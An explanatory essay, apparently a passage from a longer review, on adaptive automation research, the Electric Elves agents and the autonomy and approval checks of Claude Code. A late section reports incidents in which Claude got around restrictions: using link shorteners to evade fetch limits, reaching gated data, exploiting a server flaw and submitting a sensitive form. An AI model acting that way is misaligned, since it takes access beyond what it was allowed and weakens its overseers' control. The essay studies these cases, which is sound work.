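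O'Hara and Higgins think that adaptive automation may reduce the trade-off, because a system can use a high degree of automation when the operator needs it and a lower one the rest of the time. The operator would certainly spend less time at high automation, where the risk is greater. But many adaptive systems raise the degree of automation when the operator is overloaded, and the 1993 experiments found complacency only when people had other tasks to attend to. A failure during one of these periods would happen when the operator is least likely to notice it, so each minute at high automation could be more dangerous.

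Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work. In an earlier critique, they argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers can't deduce how people will perform in a power plant from experiments on simple tasks. They then tested for the effect with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and that they did not find the predicted effects on workload or on performance after a failure.

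Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment involved the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when automation stops working or gives bad advice. The automation in the experiment was software that helped crews carry out test procedures, and it worked correctly throughout, while a valve in the plant failed to close. Working software could easily help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and more automation could help more.

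Critics of the study also objected that its awareness test asked operators which measurements were important, so an operator could score well without knowing whether a particular valve was open. They noted that the study had only eight crews per condition and no measure of routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did follow the pattern the theory predicts.

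The point about the valve is convincing, so the simulator study can't settle how crews respond to failed automation. But that doesn't make the meta-analysis a better guide to real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues concede that it included few studies of real operators in complex settings, and they regard it as an open question whether its findings apply to such work.

### How much evidence there is for the cure

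In their 2020 review, O'Hara and Higgins looked for direct tests of whether adaptive automation helps operators deal with failures. They found one, the 1996 experiment with ten minutes of manual control, and tentatively concluded that adaptive automation helps. Their definition of adaptive automation excludes shifts on a fixed schedule, so only the performance-based group in that experiment received it.

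They found many more studies of normal operation, where adaptive automation generally improved performance. But several of these, like Wilson and Russell's, had no group with permanent automation. The comparison also affects workload results. Adaptive automation is likely to reduce workload compared with manual control but increase it compared with fixed automation, because the operator has to keep up with the changes.

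In other comparisons, the systems differed in more than whether they adapted. In a driving experiment by Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2012), an adaptive system warned drivers who were leaving their lane, while the non-adaptive system showed their lane position on a display. Drivers kept to the lane better with the adaptive system, but this may have been because a warning attracts more attention than a display, rather than because the system was adaptive.

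Most participants were students with little training, working on simplified desktop simulations. Nuclear operators are trained professionals who work in crews, with far more complicated displays and support from other specialists. O'Hara and Higgins note that professionals also approach tasks and decisions differently from novices, so researchers still need to confirm the results with real operators. They also found that research on failures had mostly dealt with automation that stops working. A gradual decline in automation that keeps running may be harder to detect, and none of the studies they reviewed tested whether operators notice it.

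## AI agents that set their own autonomy: where the precedent fits and where it fails

The adaptive systems in these experiments mostly shifted control on a fixed schedule or in response to the operator's state or performance. An agent that works on a person's behalf must instead choose whether to settle a question itself or ask the person. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California built agents that made this choice, then relied on them every day for months.

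### Electric Elves

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe the system, Electric Elves, which ten people in the group used heavily between June and December 2000. Each person's agent, named Friday, tracked his location, rescheduled meetings when he was late, put him forward to give research talks and ordered his lunch. Friday often lacked the information to decide well, and its owner, who had that information, didn't want constant questions.

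The first version of Friday learned its rules from examples. When a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked its owner what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. But once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers therefore made Friday act by itself after five minutes without an answer.

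This led to embarrassing errors. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples, and it also volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give. Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five-minute limit for his reply ran out. Another agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. The time limit had a basic flaw, because an owner's silence doesn't make his agent any better at the decision.

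In the second version, Friday planned a whole sequence of steps in advance. It could ask, wait, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again, and finally decide by itself. A simplified version of the calculation for asking first is

value of asking first = p × U + (1 − p) × F − W

where p is the chance that the owner answers in time, U is the value of his decision, F is the value of Friday's and W is the cost of waiting. Suppose U is 10, F is 1, p is 0.6 and W is 1. Asking first is then worth 5.4, while deciding at once is worth only 1. If postponing the meeting costs another 1 but raises p to 0.9, the value goes up to 7.1, so Friday should postpone. But if Friday's own decision is worth 9, it should simply decide.

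In the full model, the chance of a reply and the harm from waiting change over time. For a small meeting with the owner in his office, the researchers calculated a value of 14.8 for deciding alone, 41.9 for asking and then deciding, and −277 for asking and waiting forever. The program also effectively ruled out a fourth postponement. Owners could add their own limits, and some banned their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime.

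Scerri and colleagues report that the new agents monitored nearly 700 meetings without repeating the earlier errors. This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because the developers were among the users and judged the results themselves. Some owners started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

In the model, any answer from the owner counted as correct. That assumption is reasonable when the question is whether someone will make it to a meeting, but much less safe when an agent asks permission to run a command that its user may not read.

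### Autonomy as a design choice

Today's agents can do far more than Friday, but greater ability doesn't have to mean less supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as something developers choose separately from capability. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy, while a simple one that runs unsupervised in the background has high autonomy. Its five levels describe the user's role.

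| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the agent or shut it off |

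Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this one doesn't specify who may move the agent from one level to another. Feng and colleagues propose, however, that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. They also ask whether an agent whose goals conflict with its user's could exploit the user's inattention to gain more autonomy.

### How autonomy shifts in Claude Code

The autonomy of Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, varies in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes that autonomy jointly to the model, the user and the product's design.

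Claude affects its own level of autonomy by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Of all its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval for an action.

As users gained experience, they let Claude run without any manual approval more often, from roughly 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupted Claude more often, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

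That may be right, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings pushed new users towards approving each step. Claude classified much of the data. It may also have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessary questions. Researchers can't tell from a count of interruptions how many errors users missed, and they would need to know that to call users vigilant or complacent.

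At the time of that study, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic released an alternative, auto mode, as a preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August.

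In auto mode, a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to manual approval. This fallback is adaptive automation because the product makes the change itself.

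### A test of human approval

To justify the change, the company compared the check's decisions with people's. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The company also ran the check on the same commands. The published totals break down as follows:

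| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check stopped 89%. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have stopped only six more than the check alone. A second reviewer is most useful for the dangerous commands the check missed, but the testers caught only about 5% of those, which is lower than their overall rate.

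Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session: about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

The main problem is that Anthropic tested its own product on people who weren't working on their own projects, using commands that threatened no one's files. Moray and Inagaki's objection to the early complacency experiments applies here too, because approving commands without reading them may be a sensible use of time for someone in that position. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. The test also counted only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have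 scored 100%, and the result doesn't show how much safe work the check blocks.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

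The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the safeguards, so most of the resistance seems to come from the models themselves.

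### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that there is a more basic problem than tedious prompts, which is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while supervising an agent that produces material faster than they can read it. They start approving by habit, and over time they lose practice at the work they are supposed to judge. Companies may then train new models on these careless approvals, which would reward confident, easily skimmed summaries and so make supervision even harder.

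This position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The fall from 17% to 5% fits the claim about fatigue, with the reservations above. The claim about lost skills relies heavily on studies of people using AI for tasks such as writing essays, rather than supervising agents. The training loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence against a steady decline in engagement.

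They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Many users have adapted, but by turning off the requests for authorisation. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

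### The trigger is not the operator's state

Rouse wanted a computer that would help when the pilot had too much to do. Claude asks when it is uncertain, and the automated check intervenes when an action looks risky. Like the older critical-event triggers, neither depends on how well the operator is coping, so a user who has already answered 60 requests gets the next one in the same way as the first. Electric Elves was closer to Rouse's idea because it took into account where the owner was and how disruptive it would be to reach him.

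Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would take the operator's state into account again. An organisation could track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give an overseer who misses one a break or different work. This performance trigger would not need the usual huge database of normal behaviour, because the organisation knows the right answer to each planted error. But it is also a form of workplace surveillance, as they acknowledge, and an employer could use the results to judge staff.

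Returning to manual approval after repeated blocks brings in the user when the agent keeps attempting actions that the check flags as dangerous, and by then he may have been doing something else for an hour. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, but a coding agent can usually stop and wait while its user reads what it has done, whereas a fighter aircraft keeps flying while the pilot works out what has failed. In Anthropic's usage study, only 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models appeared irreversible. Slow takeovers should therefore do less harm with most of today's agents, although a pause can also cause problems, as it did for the colleagues waiting for an answer from Friday's owner.

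### Who controls the rule

In the NASA experiments, researchers wrote the rule for shifting control, but a modern agent's rule is partly learned. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, but no one writes down every situation in which it should ask. The Friday agent's mistakes are a small example of what can happen when an agent learns such a rule from too few cases.

Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, point out that changing a rule about who may authorise what is itself an action that someone must have authority over. Authority over the automated check is fairly clear, because the company designs it and a user or administrator can turn it off. It is less clear for the decision to stop and ask, because the model whose autonomy is in question makes that decision.

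Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups incidents involving Claude into four categories. Two involved getting around restrictions. Claude reached data that lay behind an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits in its tool for fetching web pages. The other two categories were exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off web access in all its internal tests (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*).

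When Claude got around a restriction, it gained autonomy that no one had granted. The human-factors experiments have no real counterpart to this. Operators in those experiments worried about automation that took over when it shouldn't, but the automation was following a rule that someone had given it.

The workarounds are also hard to distinguish from behaviour that users want. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude is supposed to look for another way to finish the task. The alternative is sometimes safer and sometimes just a way around the limit. Counting blocks can't fully solve this, because a workaround that the check misses isn't counted.

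### Users who never did the job by hand

Pilots and controllers train for years on the task they may have to take back, whereas an agent's user may never have done it. Even experts can lack this experience. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. They also cite research in which developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

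Training would not necessarily make these users more watchful, since experts become complacent too. Training matters more after someone notices a problem. Regular practice without AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, is much the same remedy as the manual control in the 1996 experiment, but over a longer period. It could help programmers keep their skills, but someone who never learned to program has no skill to maintain, so handing the work back to them would only leave it undone.

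### When the check beats the person

Much of the case for adaptive automation assumes that an alert operator is a worthwhile safeguard against the machine's failures. In the approval test, human review was much worse than the automated safeguard and added almost nothing to it. If that holds in ordinary use, returning to manual approval after repeated blocks replaces a good reviewer of commands with a poor one. The same problem affects the ask-first calculation from Electric Elves. If the owner's answer is less reliable than the agent's own judgement combined with a check, asking lowers the value of the decision even when the owner replies at once.

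But this applies only to supervision in which users approve commands one at a time. Anthropic found that users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Most commands are probably harmless, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because it is dangerous. Still, users clearly engage with plans. Reviewing a plan also lets them decide things that a check for dangerous commands can't, such as whether they want the result at all.

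The comparison also leaves out more deliberate forms of review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing the user all the changes together, with explicit verification before consequential steps. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. To test whether people would catch more in these reviews, researchers could adapt the same experiment, planting a serious flaw in a plan or a finished batch of work instead of a single command.
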